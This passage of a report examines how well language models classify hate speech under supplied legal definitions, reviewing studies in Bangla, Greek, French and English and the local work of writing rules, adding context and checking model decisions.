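One post in von Cossel's paper says that ethnic Germans are subhuman and deserve "to be wiped out". It calls for violence against a protected group, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. Von Cossel answers no to the third, reasoning that a majority group doesn't face a realistic threat of exclusion. A model that classified the post only by its call for violence would wrongly label it illegal.

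Von Cossel works for the company behind the method, so an independent test would be valuable. The tree also gives the model selected legal material for each question, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from splitting the law up. A team in a country without detailed legal commentaries would have to write much of that material itself.

### Tests in Bangla and Greek

There is less evidence for low-resource languages. OpenAI tested its policy-following model in 14 languages, but according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the test measured chat performance. The test did not directly assess whether the model could classify posts under a supplied policy.

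*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. The models had to choose between "not hateful" and five overlapping labels for harmful content, such as "offensive" and "harmful". Several large models had F1 scores below 45% on some categories. Scores improved when Hasan and colleagues offered fewer options, especially when they removed "offensive", so the labels were part of the difficulty.

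The labels also don't follow a group-based definition of hate speech. One comment demands that a man called Papon be beaten with shoes and thrown out of the BCB, Bangladesh's cricket board. The dataset labels it as violence, one of its forms of hate speech. A model applying the UN definition would probably call it a threat against an individual, and the test would mark that answer wrong.

To measure bias, Hasan and colleagues kept each comment the same but changed the identity that the prompt assigned to the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different labels to 31% of comments when the identity changed from "journalist" to "not journalist". Qwen 2.5 changed its labels for fewer than 1% when the identity switched between "female" and "not female". A model whose labels depend on such a detail is a poor annotator, but this test doesn't show whether a model misses attacks on Hindus more often than attacks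 on Muslims. Testing for that would require pairs of comments that differ only in the group attacked.

Some models, including OpenAI's o1, gave fairly consistent results across four prompts of increasing detail, while others varied widely with the wording. Most models also produced explanations that scored as very similar to human ones, even when their labels were wrong, though Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that these similarity scores tend to be high anyway. Still, a fluent explanation isn't evidence that the label is correct.

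*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) combines the UN definition with lists of derogatory words in English, French and Greek. Each entry describes a word's harmless and offensive meanings. The Greek word *αδελφή*, for example, can mean "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for a gay man. When a listed word appears in a post, a language model decides which meaning applies. In a separate step, the model looks for attacks on a group that use none of the listed words. It then explains why the system flagged the post.

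Liartis and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and smaller models based on Llama. Eighteen people who work with organisations concerned with hate speech, digital rights and online safety labelled 1,600 tweets and rated the explanations.

| | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on the list | 3,904 | 1,644 | 288 |
| Claude's flagged tweets that were hateful | 92% | 96% | 75% |
| Hateful tweets that Claude found | 89% | 91% | 92% |
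| Claude's F1 without and with the word list | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.81, 0.83 |
| Smaller model's F1 without and with the word list | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.84 |
| Average rating of Claude's explanations, out of 5 | 4.24 | 4.45 | 3.35 |

Claude was wrong about a quarter of the Greek tweets it flagged, which Liartis and colleagues attribute to its weaker Greek. The choice of tweets may also have contributed, because they came from a dataset of offensive language and probably included many that were rude but didn't attack a group. A much smaller model adapted to Greek did about as well as Claude, which suggests that training in the language can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

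Liartis and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between English instructions and instructions in the language of the posts. This may not hold for Burmese or Tigrinya, which have far fewer resources than Greek. The choice of language can also change the rule. The Amharic and English texts of Ethiopia's proclamation differ in their main verb, so a model that applied each version correctly could reach different verdicts.

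The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the Bangla and Greek scores do not show the limit of what current models can do.

### The work left for local people

Local people still have to write the rule, and mistakes in it matter more when a model follows instructions well. If such a model had been given only Meta's translation of "tugeges", which gave the word an ethnic meaning, that translation would have justified removing the comment about Gachagua's supporters.

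Local people also have to supply context that isn't in the post. For example, a prompt could include a dated note that a crowd burned the traders' stalls last week, which would help a model judge the risk of violence. Someone who follows local events would have to write the note and remove it when it no longer applied.

Labelled examples can also pass on local knowledge. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes prompts with ten earlier decisions for each of ten labels. The full set was too long for the open models it tested, so it divided the labels into three groups and prompted the model once for each group. A team could ask annotators to choose borderline posts as examples, which would take much less work than labelling a training set.

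Finally, local people have to check the model's decisions against posts they have labelled under the same definition. A good test would also change one clause of the definition at a time. If a team adds sexual orientation to the Ethiopian definition, the model should start flagging attacks on gay people, and its other decisions should stay the same.

The check should include random posts as well as difficult ones. Tonneau and colleagues estimated a rate for Twitter equivalent to 29 hateful tweets in 10,000. A model that found all 29 but also flagged 1% of the harmless tweets would wrongly flag about 100. More than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong, so someone who knows the language would still need to read the flagged tweets before a platform removed anything.
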